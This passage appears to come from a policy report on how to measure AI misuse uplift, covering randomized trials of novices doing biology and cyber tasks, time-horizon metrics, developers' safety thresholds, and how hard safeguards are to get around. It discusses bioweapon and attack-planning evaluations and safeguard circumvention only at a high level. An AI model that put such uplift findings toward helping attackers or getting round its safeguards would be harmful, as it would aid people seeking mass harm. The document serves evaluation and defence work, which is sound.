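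Better AI tools seem a more likely cause. They would have increased the number of AI-made images but not the number of ordinary pornographic ones, so the comparison sections could not adjust for them. The rise on Website A also began in mid-March, before the vote, and 4chan had been offline for 11 days in April. The study therefore shows that the law and the shutdown did not stop the growth, but it does not show that they had no effect.

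The law did little to increase the effort required. Its requirement that platforms remove images on request took effect only in May 2026, after the study ended, and the researchers found no sign of removals on the three sites. According to *It Takes a Forum* (2026), forum users know that the law targets platforms and people who share the images, so they continue to request images and teach others how to make them.

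X was in a much stronger position than Congress because it controlled the tool, the place where the pictures appeared and the audience, so a single decision could make all three harder to reach. No single owner controls all three on the forums. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts from 4chan's request board, 86% were requests for other users to make a fake sexual image, often of a girlfriend, colleague or classmate, and volunteers supplied many of these images for free. Someone Grok refuses can still ask there, but has to find the board, upload the photograph and wait for a stranger to reply.

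## Controlled trials of AI help: what they record and what they leave out

In an *uplift trial*, the organisers decide who gets to use the AI, so the trial can show what the same people would have managed without it, which forum records and police cases can't. Most of these trials measure whether people succeed or how good their plans are, and only a few also measure how long the work takes.

### How an uplift trial works

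Organisers of these trials recruit people whose skill level they know, such as students with almost no laboratory experience. They randomly assign some of them to use AI models as well as the internet, and the rest to use the internet alone. Everyone attempts the same stand-in for a dangerous task, such as producing a harmless virus or writing a plan that nobody will carry out. When time runs out, graders score the results without knowing who had access to AI. The difference between the two groups' results is called the uplift.

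Participants know whether they have AI, because researchers can't give the other group a placebo chatbot. Those who expect it to help may try harder or trust bad answers. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run or were running such trials. One expected cheating by the group without AI to be a bigger problem than in a drug trial, where patients who aren't given the drug usually can't get it elsewhere. Another complained that AI developers' reports often leave out even the time limit: "Did they have a day to do the task? A week?"

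### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The 153-novice trial that Transformer reported is the largest in a real laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in summer 2025. Participants had goals, a stocked laboratory and a list of materials, but no instructions. The organisers let 77 of them use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters off, while the other 76 had only the internet.

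The main outcome was success at three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three. The organisers had planned for success rates of 40% with AI and 19% without it. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, so the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that AI didn't help.

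Hong and colleagues also recorded time and partial progress. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group (*p* = 0.059). The AI group succeeded about six days sooner on average (*p* = 0.02) and needed fewer attempts. The groups did not differ significantly in speed on the other tasks.

The six-day figure reflects success rates as well as speed, because this kind of average counts people who never succeeded as if they had finished on the last day. If the successful people in both groups had finished 25 days before the end, the AI group's higher success rate alone would have produced a gap of more than three days.

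The researchers also split four of the tasks into 22 steps. On 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group than of the other participants completed the step. AI seems to have helped people get started. The AI group requested its first materials sooner, for instance, though it chose the right ones about as often as the other participants. After seeing the results, the researchers designed an analysis that combined all the tasks. It estimated that people with AI succeeded at a typical task 1.4 times as often as people without it, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

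People with AI may have got a little further, but the two groups reported similar effort and frustration on a standard questionnaire. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

### Biology at a computer

AI helped much more with biology problems that people could solve at a desk. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices eight sets of problems, with time limits from 1.5 to 13 hours. AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The 47 participants with science or engineering backgrounds were randomly assigned to groups, while the other ten alternated between working with and without AI.

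Zhang and colleagues report an odds ratio of 4.16 but write that AI made novices 4.16 times more accurate, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, repeats the claim. An accuracy of 5% means odds of 1 to 19, and multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives an accuracy of about 18%. Accuracy therefore rose about 3.6-fold, which is still a large effect.

The main outcome was accuracy, but participants also entered their best answer so far at regular intervals. The AI group's scores improved over time on most problem sets, while those of the internet group, which had no AI, barely changed. Comparing how long each group took to reach the same score could in principle show how much time AI saves. But in most cases the internet group had not reached the AI group's scores when time ran out, so the data give no upper limit on the time saved.

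Novices with AI also beat experts without it on three of the four problem sets that allowed a comparison. However, the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to 90 minutes for the same kinds of question. The result suggests that AI and extra time together can replace expertise, but it doesn't show how much of the novices' advantage came from AI.

People with AI did no better on one long virology exercise, scoring 53% compared with 58% for people without it. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because they gave every participant the key scientific paper. If so, much of AI's benefit elsewhere may have come from saving people the effort of finding the right source. But the researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so the result isn't very reliable.

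### Trials by AI developers

In January 2024, OpenAI published a trial with 50 biology experts and 50 students that measured how accurate their answers were, how long they took, and how difficult they found the tasks. On a ten-point scale, accuracy was higher with AI by 0.88 points among the experts and 0.25 among the students, but neither difference was statistically significant. The models are now obsolete, but the study shows that a developer can measure effort and success in the same trial.

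Few AI developers had run human trials by mid-2025. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) lists only one of seven companies, Anthropic, as having run one. Its participants, in groups of 8 to 10, had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon.

Anthropic describes a later trial in the *system card*, or safety report, for its model Claude Mythos Preview. Biologists with PhDs but no weapons experience had 16 hours to write a laboratory protocol for a difficult virus, and none produced a complete one. Graders checked 18 points at which a mistake would make the whole procedure fail. Anthropic reports an average of 4.3 such mistakes with Mythos Preview and 6.6 with an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. The Mythos Preview group did significantly better than a comparison group with only the internet, but that group had just six people.

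Time came up only in a separate exercise, in which more than a dozen specialists rated the model's help from 0 to 4. The median rating was 2, defined in part as saving an expert "meaningful time". Specialists said the model could compress weeks of reading across several fields into a single session.

Anthropic counts a median of 2 as a meaningful sign of danger for known weapons. For its higher threshold, which covers new and more destructive weapons, it explicitly excludes help that only makes people more productive. This exclusion is reasonable if the main obstacle is a lack of original ideas, but less reasonable if an expert team already has the ideas and lacks the time to test them.

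Amazon ran a much larger trial, reported in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), in which 527 non-experts wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. According to the introduction, AI may reduce the "time, skill, judgment, or tacit knowledge" an attacker needs, but the graders scored only the plans' quality and chances of success. By the study's criteria, AI gave material uplift only for radiological attacks. Amazon then changed the model's training and filters, and a repeat test found no uplift above the threshold.

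An improvement counted as material only if it appeared both among people who used AI from the start and among people who used it on a second day to revise a plan they had written without it. Nobody revised a plan without AI, so the second group's improvement may partly reflect the extra day's work.

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a small trial that compared a new model, Beam, with an existing one, Kimi K3. Novices wrote plans for reconstructing a virus, and those who used Beam got lower marks, though the difference was not statistically significant. This kind of comparison helps a developer decide whether a release would add to the existing risk. But if every developer compares its model only with the latest rival, a series of small increases in risk could each look harmless even as they add up. One of the experts Paskov and colleagues interviewed called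 this a "boiling frog" problem.

### Novice attackers

In cybersecurity, *Script Kiddie Uplift* (Che, Poveda and colleagues) tested 38 novices on eight tasks that an unskilled attacker might try. The study divided each task into steps and compared people who had AI-written code with people who had only the internet. Over 101 attempts, people with the code completed 0.88 more steps on average (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71). A second analysis, which combined separate estimates for the eight tasks, also found an advantage for people with the code, but that result could easily be due to chance.

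Among people who worked both with and without the code, the weaker performers closed 47% of the gap with the best. Some of that gain may be regression to the mean, since anyone who does badly through bad luck will usually do better next time. Still, the result is some evidence against the forum complaints that beginners get nothing out of AI, because completing one more step is progress even if it falls short of a finished attack.

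*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) followed a novice who used AI in hacking contests and reported signs of faster progress. It compared the novice's contest results with other people's, which is much weaker evidence than a control group would provide.

The main trials differ in what they can reveal about effort:

| Trial | Main outcome | Evidence on time or effort |
|---|---|---|
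| OpenAI, 2024 | Quality of answers | Time taken and self-rated difficulty |
| Hong and colleagues | Completing three laboratory tasks | Days to success, number of attempts, steps completed and self-rated effort |
| Zhang and colleagues | Correct answers | Scores at intervals up to the time limit |
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview | Mistakes in a written protocol | Specialists' opinions, from a separate exercise |
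| Gupta and colleagues | Experts' ratings of attack plans | None among the scores |
| Che and colleagues | Steps completed | Progress in steps, not hours |

### Task length and price per task

In automated tests, the model does the whole task alone. METR, an American group that evaluates AI models, summarises the results as a *time horizon*. Its researchers time skilled people on a range of tasks, run a model on the same tasks, and estimate the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The UK AI Security Institute uses a similar measure for cybersecurity tasks.

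A four-hour time horizon doesn't mean that a model saves its user four hours. The four hours are what a skilled person would need, while the user may be a beginner or may have an easier way to get the same result. The user also has to set up each attempt and check it. Suppose a person would need *H* hours without the model and spends *r* hours setting up and checking each attempt, and the model succeeds with probability *s*. On average it takes 1/*s* attempts to get one success, so

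time saved = *H* − *r*/*s*.

The table applies this formula to three invented people who use the same model for the same four-hour task, with a success rate of 50%.

| User | Time without the model | Time per attempt | Total time with the model | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled person | 4 hours | 15 minutes | 30 minutes | 3.5 hours |
| Beginner | 40 hours | 3 hours | 6 hours | 34 hours |
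| Someone who already has a program for the task | 10 minutes | 15 minutes | 30 minutes | −20 minutes |

The last row resembles the position of many criminals on the forums, who already relied on other people's tools. The formula also assumes that users can recognise a failed attempt and that a second try is as likely to work as the first. Beginners often can't recognise a failure, and some models will fail at the same point every time. Paskov and colleagues note that some trials have found no improvement from AI, so a strong score on an automated test doesn't guarantee that people will work faster.

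*Price per completed task* is the cost of one attempt divided by the success rate. If an attempt costs $2 and a quarter of attempts succeed, a completed task costs $8 on average. This measure is closer to effort, because money is part of what a person must spend to act. But it leaves out the user's time. If the user spends 15 minutes checking each attempt, a completed task also takes an average of one hour of checking, which is worth more than the $8 to someone who earns $20 an hour.

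### What a time limit can hide

A trial that records only whether people succeed can miss a large time saving if its time limit is too short or too long. Suppose a task takes people a median of 60 hours without AI and 30 hours with it, and individual times follow a lognormal distribution with a σ of 0.5. AI halves the median time in every row of this table, but the success rates with and without AI differ greatly only in the middle row.

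| Time limit | Success without AI | Success with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 0% | 1% |
| 40 hours | 21% | 72% |
| 150 hours | 97% | almost 100% |

The three core tasks in the trial by Hong and colleagues, which hardly anyone completed, may be like the top row. With another eight weeks, the two groups' results might have differed widely, or both groups might still have been stuck. The cell-growing task was closer to the middle row, which probably helps explain why it produced the clearest difference.

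*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that a model can improve measures such as speed without improving the user's skill. This is a good reason not to judge a teaching tool by how fast students finish. It matters much less for misuse, because an attack does the same harm whether or not the attacker gained any skill.

### Volunteers who are paid to continue

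Hong and colleagues paid participants by the hour and added a bonus for completing the study. Participants attended an average of 37 of the 39 sessions, and the full programme totalled 156 hours. In the first group of the threshold model, where the median limit was 2 hours, fewer than one person in 500 would spend 156 hours on a harmful act. Paying participants to continue therefore removes much of the barrier that effort creates outside a trial.

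Paying participants could make AI's effect look smaller than it is. Without pay, more people in the internet group might have given up at the early steps where AI seemed to help, widening the gap between the groups. But people with AI might also have quit once it gave them bad advice. The trial can't show which would have happened.

Hourly pay also gives participants little reason to hurry or succeed. Most participants in Zhang and colleagues' written tasks were hourly staff who got no bonus for good answers. A real attacker may want the result far more, and Paskov and colleagues' interviewees worried that students and professionals are poor stand-ins for people with other motives. Trial organisers can match an attacker's education fairly well, but they can't recruit people for their willingness to do harm.

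### Models change faster than trials

In an essay published by METR (2026), one of the trial's co-authors reports that four new frontier models came out during its eight weeks. Setting up the trial took four people more than a year, and it cost $1.9 million. Its results appeared in February 2026, about six months after the last session, and the models it tested are now well over a year old.

In one trial, participants could use some new models as they were released, so people who worked on a task in August had different help from those who worked on it in June. Zhang and colleagues also added a model halfway through their study. Developers sometimes change a model without announcing it, and one person interviewed by Paskov and colleagues noticed the same model refusing more requests than before. Repeating a trial with a newer model usually means recruiting new people, which rerunning an automated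 test doesn't require.

Users may also have become better at working with AI since the laboratory trial. In that trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model diagnose the problem. The METR essay leaves open whether trials overstate or understate AI's real-world effect, but the 2025 results are more likely to understate what a novice could do with today's best models.

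### Nobody had to decide to start

All the trials, including the laboratory trial, asked people to attempt the task, so none measured how many would have started unasked. In the threshold model, a trial can help estimate how much AI help reduces the effort required, but not how many more people would then act.

In the laboratory trial, people without AI became more convinced between the second and eighth weeks that it would have helped them, while people who had it became less convinced that it did. If would-be offenders also overestimate AI's help, publicity about it could lead more people to start than its real benefits would justify, and many of them would then give up.

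Even a reliable measure of uplift can't be converted directly into a number of attacks. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought that if a future trial showed a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would only double. This is their judgement, as no trial has measured the link between uplift and outbreaks.

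Phased releases might provide some of the missing evidence. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees pointed out that companies often release a product to some users before others. If chance or server capacity determines who gets it first, researchers could compare what the two groups choose to do. This would work for common abuses, such as fraud or sexual images, but biological attacks are far too rare for the comparison to detect a change.

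## Measuring time and skill in AI misuse evaluations

AI developers run uplift trials and automated tests largely to find out whether a model has crossed a danger threshold set in advance. The biggest companies publish these thresholds in safety frameworks, along with the precautions they will take when a model reaches one. Most misuse thresholds concern what a model enables people to do, and few concern how much time or skill it saves them.

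### What the safety frameworks ask

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a "High" threshold for biology and chemistry, which a model crosses if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats. The framework counts anyone with a basic technical background in the subject as a novice. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a similar threshold for models that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to obtain and use biological or chemical weapons.

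Both thresholds are yes-or-no tests of capability, and neither specifies how many novices must benefit. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary, points out that OpenAI's wording could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) comes closer to accounting for effort. Its thresholds for weapons and cyber attacks refer to uplift that results in "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm depends partly on how many people try, so a model that only saved time could in principle cross them. But the framework gives no method for estimating how a model would change the number of attempts. OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity also partly concerns effort, since a model can meet it by removing "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations".

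The same companies do measure speed when the subject is AI research. A model can reach OpenAI's most serious threshold for self-improvement by producing a new generation of AI in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Anthropic's equivalent includes a doubling in the rate of AI progress. They could set a similar threshold for weapons, such as halving the time a novice needs, but they have not.

Time savings may still influence their decisions informally, since the specialists who rated Claude Mythos Preview considered them. According to *CB Threat Models*, an outside summary, the model had probably crossed Anthropic's threshold for known weapons.

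A yes-or-no threshold is at least easy to act on. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. It paused internal work that did not yet meet its stricter security rules. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September, confirmed that the model had reached that level. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company says it is rewriting the framework, most of which dates from 2023, so its thresholds may change.

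The frameworks cover only extreme harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as at least thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Most fraud, attacks on websites and fake sexual images fall far below that level and come under the companies' ordinary usage rules. Yet small changes in effort probably matter most for these common harms.

### Four numbers to multiply

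The usual way to combine capability with effort is to multiply four terms:

expected harm = number of actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × damage per success.

A trial that records whether people complete a task mainly helps estimate the third term. The effort required affects the first two terms, because it influences how many people start and how often each can try.

In *The PPOu Framework*, Goldstein and Sastry (2024) distinguish between whether a system could serve a harmful purpose at all, how well it does so, and whether people use it that way in practice. They include cost-effectiveness in the second category and treat it as a guide to how likely a bad actor is to use the system.

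In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) tried to quantify all four terms by modelling nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by governments. For each kind, they used police data, security companies' reports and past cases to estimate the risk without AI. They then estimated how each term would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve test problems of a given difficulty.

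Nine cybersecurity experts supplied these estimates for one of the nine attacks. In a procedure called a Delphi study, they answered once, discussed their disagreements, and then answered again. AI models simulating experts also produced estimates. The researchers combined the answers by repeatedly drawing random values from each expert's range and multiplying them.

In the models, the AI of the time increased expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios. All four terms contributed, and none was the main cause in every scenario. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions.

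The experts disagreed far more about quantities, including the number of attempts per attacker per year, than about the chance of success. Their disagreement also grew with the difficulty of the problems the AI could solve. Part of this is arithmetic, because a 30% chance of success can rise only a little more than threefold before it reaches 100%, while the number of attempts has no cap. The rest probably reflects a lack of data, since nobody records attacks that people considered and abandoned.

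The AI-simulated experts' probability estimates roughly matched those of the human experts, but their estimates of increases in quantities were often much smaller. The AI models had no better information about attackers' habits, so this difference doesn't show that the human experts were exaggerating.

In some scenarios, Murray and colleagues assume that an attacker's preparations always succeed, and account for failed preparation by lowering the number of attempts. This avoids counting the same failure twice, but it makes effort hard to see in these models, because the number of attempts then depends both on how often people want to attack and on how often they give up while preparing. A tool that helped them prepare would look the same as an increase in motivation.

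### Saving time or raising the success rate

The threshold model can show how much the first two terms might matter. Suppose the invented population of a million people, with a median limit of 2 hours, faces a harmful task that takes 40 hours and succeeds 30% of the time. Without AI, 22,900 people attempt it and about 6,900 succeed. One AI model halves the time without changing the success rate, while another raises the success rate to 40% without saving any time.

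| Who attempts the task | Successes without AI | AI halves the time | AI raises success to 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A million people with a median limit of 2 hours | 6,900 | 18,700 | 9,200 |
| 1,000 committed actors, one attempt each | 300 | 300 | 400 |
| 1,000 committed actors, each with 1,000 hours to spend | 7,500 | 15,000 | 10,000 |

In the large group, the time-saving model does far more harm. The other model would have to raise the success rate from 30% to 82% to match it. Yet a test of capability alone would rank the other model as more harmful.

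The order reverses for committed attackers who make a single attempt, because they would have spent the 40 hours anyway. It reverses again if they use the saved time to make more attempts. So an evaluator also needs to know whether the attackers would stop after one attempt.

The 9,200 figure is probably too low, because a higher chance of success also makes the task more attractive. Suppose people's limits rise in proportion to the chance of success, as they would in Becker's model if punishment played no part. Limits then rise by a third, 35,500 people make an attempt, and about 14,200 succeed. That is still fewer than the 18,700 who succeed when AI halves the time the task takes.

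However, the comparison depends on the spread of the limits. With the narrower spread (σ = 0.5), almost nobody would attempt the task at either 40 or 20 hours, so neither model would do measurable harm in the large group.

When attempts are numerous, the ratio between two success rates is more informative than the difference. Gupta and colleagues, in the Amazon study of attack plans, required any improvement to be at least a tenth of the scale, which on a scale of probabilities means ten percentage points. A rise from 5% to 14% would fall short even though it would nearly triple the number of successful attacks, while a rise from 60% to 70%, which would add only a sixth, could qualify.

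### Putting effort into a safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google requires one before releasing a model that has reached a critical threshold, except for some small, restricted releases. When it judges the remaining risk, it may consider how hard the model's safeguards are to get around, how many people will have access, and how often people have attempted such misuse before. Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong case that their safeguards are "difficult to reliably, sustainably circumvent".

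The threshold model gives one way to turn that difficulty into an estimate of risk. Suppose an AI model would cut the 40-hour task to 20 hours, but getting around its safeguards takes 10 hours. The misuse then takes 30 hours in total, and 35,500 people in the large group attempt it, compared with 62,400 if the AI model had no safeguards and 22,900 if it did not exist. The safeguards prevent about two-thirds of the attempts the AI model would otherwise add, even if everyone who spends the 10 hours gets past them. An evaluator who recorded only that testers got past the safeguards would have concluded that the safeguards failed.

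This calculation assumes that every user has to put in the 10 hours. If one person publishes a method that others can copy in a minute, the safeguards add almost nothing until the company blocks that method. The safety case should therefore include how quickly the company blocks such methods, as well as how long the testers needed. Anthropic (2026) describes plans from 2024 for finding and fixing them quickly. Skilled testers may also be much faster than ordinary users, in which case their times would understate the protection against beginners.

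The main weakness is the curve that converts hours into attempts. For fraud or sexual images, a company could estimate part of it from its own records by checking how requests change when it tightens or relaxes a safeguard. No comparable data exist for biological weapons, so a safety case that gave a precise number of prevented attacks would deserve little trust.

### People who don't finish

Averaging how long people took is a misleading way to measure time savings when some of them never finish. In a hypothetical trial, ten people work with AI and ten with only the internet, for up to 40 hours. Two people in the internet group finish, after 10 and 20 hours. Eight people in the AI group finish, one every four hours from hour 8 to hour 36.

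| | People who finished | Average time of those who finished | Average if the others count as 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 2 of 10 | 15 hours | 35 hours |
| With AI | 8 of 10 | 22 hours | 25.6 hours |

Averaging only the people who finished makes AI look seven hours slower, because AI enabled slower people to finish. Counting everyone, including those who did not finish, shows that AI saved an average of about nine hours within the 40-hour limit. The six-day advantage in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues is also an average over all participants. Evaluators should report this average next to the success rate.

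Medical researchers have long had the same problem with patients who are still alive when a study ends. They estimate the share of people for whom the event has not yet happened by time *t*:

*S*(*t*) = product of (1 − *d*/*n*) over every time up to *t* at which somebody finished,

where *d* is the number who finished at that moment and *n* is the number still working just before it. In the invented trial, half of the AI group had finished after 24 hours. The internet group's median is unknown, except that it is more than 40 hours. That is a more honest answer than a guess, and it still shows that AI reduced the median by at least 16 hours.

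The formula also handles people who leave early, but it assumes they would have finished at the same rate as those who stayed. That is unlikely if they left because they were stuck. Evaluators should record giving up as a separate outcome and show how many people had finished, had given up, or were still working at each hour.

To learn much from drop-outs, evaluators would have to stop paying people to persist. They could pay everyone the same fee and let them leave whenever they like. The time at which each person gave up would then give some indication of their limit. But someone's patience with a harmless exercise is a poor guide to how long they would spend on a crime, so it would be more useful to compare drop-outs between people with AI and people without it. If half as many people gave up with AI, that would suggest the tool helps people through the parts where they usually stop.

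A good evaluation would record both how long the user waits and how long the user works, because the two can differ widely. If an AI agent runs for ten hours while its user sleeps, the user has waited ten hours but worked for perhaps ten minutes. Waiting time matters for harms driven by a passing impulse, and working time matters more for long projects.

### Skill, money and the hardest step

Most trials recruit people from a narrow range of skill. Gupta and colleagues, for example, accepted people for the biology and chemistry tasks only if they had some relevant education or experience but had not finished a degree in the subject. This is suitable for testing a threshold defined for novices, but it can't show whether AI gives more help to complete beginners or to experts.

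An evaluator could instead test unaided people at several levels of training and see which level matches the novices who have AI. If the novices do as well as third-year students, AI has replaced roughly three years of study for that task. This could be much more time than the hours saved during the trial, which doesn't count participants' earlier education. The comparison can mislead when the task is a written one, because a novice who produces a good plan may still lack the practical skill to carry it out. Dividing participants into many small groups also increases the risk that one group will do well by luck, so researchers should choose the groups in advance.

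Evaluations rarely report costs, although OpenAI considers them when deciding which dangers to track. Its rules count an outcome as new if people could not previously have achieved it at that scale or "for that cost". A trial could record spending on the model, equipment, paid help and failed attempts. It would also have to count anything the organisers provide for free, since an attacker has to buy it.

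It is better to report hours and dollars separately than to convert the money into hours, because converting would hide how much harder it is for some people to pay. A $20 subscription is an hour's pay for one person, but may be out of reach for a teenager without a bank card.

Evaluators should also find out which step remains hardest. In the model by Murray and colleagues, an attacker has to succeed at every step, so one hard step limits the whole attack. If four steps each have a 90% chance of success and a fifth has a 5% chance, about 3% of attempts succeed. Making the four easier steps certain raises that to only 5%, whereas raising the hard step to 50% brings it to 33%.

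Few participants in a trial may reach the later steps, which makes those steps hard to study. Organisers can start some participants partway through, with the earlier work already done. But the result may not last, because a step that stops everyone today may be easy with next year's model, or an attacker may pay someone to do it.

### Rare attacks by determined groups

The best argument for concentrating on capability is that the worst attacks are rare and the people behind them are committed. Anthropic's separate threshold for new chemical and biological weapons concerns teams with millions of dollars and well-trained scientists. Such a team will not abandon its plans because a task takes 40 hours longer. Being unable to recruit a specialist could stop it, so it makes sense to ask whether a model can replace that specialist.

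This is a good reason to keep testing capability, but time can matter even to a team that never loses interest, because a longer secret project is more likely to be discovered. If the police have a 5% chance of discovering a project each month, 29% of two-year projects will finish undetected, compared with 54% of one-year projects. Halving the time would nearly double the number completed, even if the teams became no more capable. Gupta and colleagues asked experts to estimate whether security forces would interrupt each stage of a plan, but didn't score how long each stage would take.

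A harder objection is that nobody knows how the number of attempts at such attacks depends on the effort required. We can't learn this from natural experiments because such attacks are too rare.

An evaluator who reports only the change in success and treats it as the change in risk still relies on an uncertain assumption, that the number of attempts will stay the same. Reporting the hours saved and then showing the risk under several assumptions about attempts would be more honest. The trials already bring people together for days or weeks, so recording when each person finishes or gives up would take little extra work. Other researchers could use those records later if evidence about attempts improves.

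The objection is also much weaker for common harms such as fraud, where companies can observe thousands of attempts.

### Hours that mislead

Time measurements are also easy to distort. A developer that wanted its model to look safe could give the comparison group excellent instructions, choose a task that AI does badly, or leave out the time people spent learning. One that wanted to advertise the model's usefulness could do the opposite. Success rates have the same problem, because whoever sets the deadline and the pass mark can change the result. Publishing the plan in advance and having an outside organisation run the trial would make both measures harder to distort.

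OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could report different savings in time and skill for equally capable models because they use different starting points for comparison. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, Google with a world without generative AI, and Anthropic, for new weapons, with something like the best AI models of 2023. Reporting the savings against both a shared fixed starting point and today's best alternative would show whether small increases in risk are adding up.

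Cybench, one of the automated tests that Murray and colleagues used, ranks its problems by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. The researchers warn that a problem may take a long time because it is tedious, without being technically difficult. This is a flaw in a test of capability but useful in a test of effort, because tedious work is what people may avoid and a machine can do for them.

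### Defenders save time too

AI also saves time for people trying to prevent harm. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues that AI has opened a "defender's window", in which people who protect computer systems have a meaningful but perhaps temporary advantage. If so, a trial that timed only attackers would overstate the danger.

Whether the two effects cancel out depends on how much AI speeds up each side. In the earlier example, half of the remaining vulnerable computers got a fix each week, so an attacker who needed four weeks to write a program found about 6% of the original number still vulnerable. That figure stays the same if AI doubles the speed of both the attacker and the fixes, but rises to 25% if AI doubles only the attacker's speed.

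Even if AI speeds up attackers and defenders equally, faster attacks may attract more attackers, so the total harm could still increase. Some victims also have no defensive work that AI could speed up. For example, a woman whose photograph a stranger has altered gains little from better software for finding security flaws. Evaluators could measure defenders' time in cybersecurity, where both sides do similar work, but they shouldn't assume that AI helps defenders as much as attackers elsewhere.

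### Friction as a safeguard, and who pays for it

If effort holds people back, a company can deliberately add some, for example by checking users' identities, charging for access, or making them wait before using a risky feature. Google lists user verification among its possible safeguards. But every such obstacle also affects honest people.

Suppose a company requires ten million honest users to complete a ten-minute identity check. They would spend about 1.7 million hours on it, worth about $33 million at $20 an hour. If the check prevents 2,000 harmful uses, each one costs nearly $17,000 to prevent. That may be worth paying to stop serious frauds, but not spam. If the company could limit the check to the one user in a thousand who asks for something risky, and still prevent all 2,000 harmful uses, the cost would fall to about $17 each.

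Honest users will also give up if a task becomes too much trouble, and many of them have only a small reason to use the model. If their median limit were 15 minutes, with the same wide spread as before, a ten-minute check would deter 39% of them but only about 1% of the people willing to attempt a 20-hour fraud. Added effort mostly deters people with little motivation, and offenders may be more motivated than everyone else.

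The same check could be very effective against a harm that takes seconds. In the earlier invented example, where people's median limit was one minute, 82% would make an abusive picture if it took 15 seconds, but only 6% would if they first had to spend ten minutes proving who they were. Friction is therefore probably best used against quick, impulsive misuse, which matters to many victims but falls outside the frameworks.

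The kinds of friction also differ in how they burden honest users. An identity check makes it easier to trace an offender, but honest users have to hand over private information, and some have no suitable documents. Charging for access, as X did with Grok's image tool, removes many casual users but also shuts out students and people in poorer countries. A one-day wait would barely inconvenience most honest users who want to edit a stranger's photograph, but it could be disastrous when someone needs to analyse an attack on a hospital's computers.

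Some legitimate work, especially in biology and cybersecurity, looks risky however carefully a company defines what it allows. A company can vet the people who do this work once and then give them easier access. Anthropic proposed in 2024 to judge potential partners on their trustworthiness and the benefits of their work. Google is expanding access to its AI models for trusted researchers, governments and biosecurity organisations, according to Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026). A large university can probably get through the vetting easily, but an independent researcher may not know whom to ask.

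The effect of adding friction to one product is also limited by how much effort the alternatives require. If an attacker can do the same job in 25 hours with a freely downloadable model, a company that raises the effort on its own product from 20 hours to 30 will raise the attacker's effort only to 25. In the large group, attempts would fall from 62,400 to 46,100, rather than to the 35,500 expected at 30 hours. Google's framework allows for this by treating a release as less risky when similar models with weaker safeguards are already public. This reasoning is sound for a single release, but if every company follows it, each can use another's weak safeguards to justify its own, and none has much reason to add friction first.
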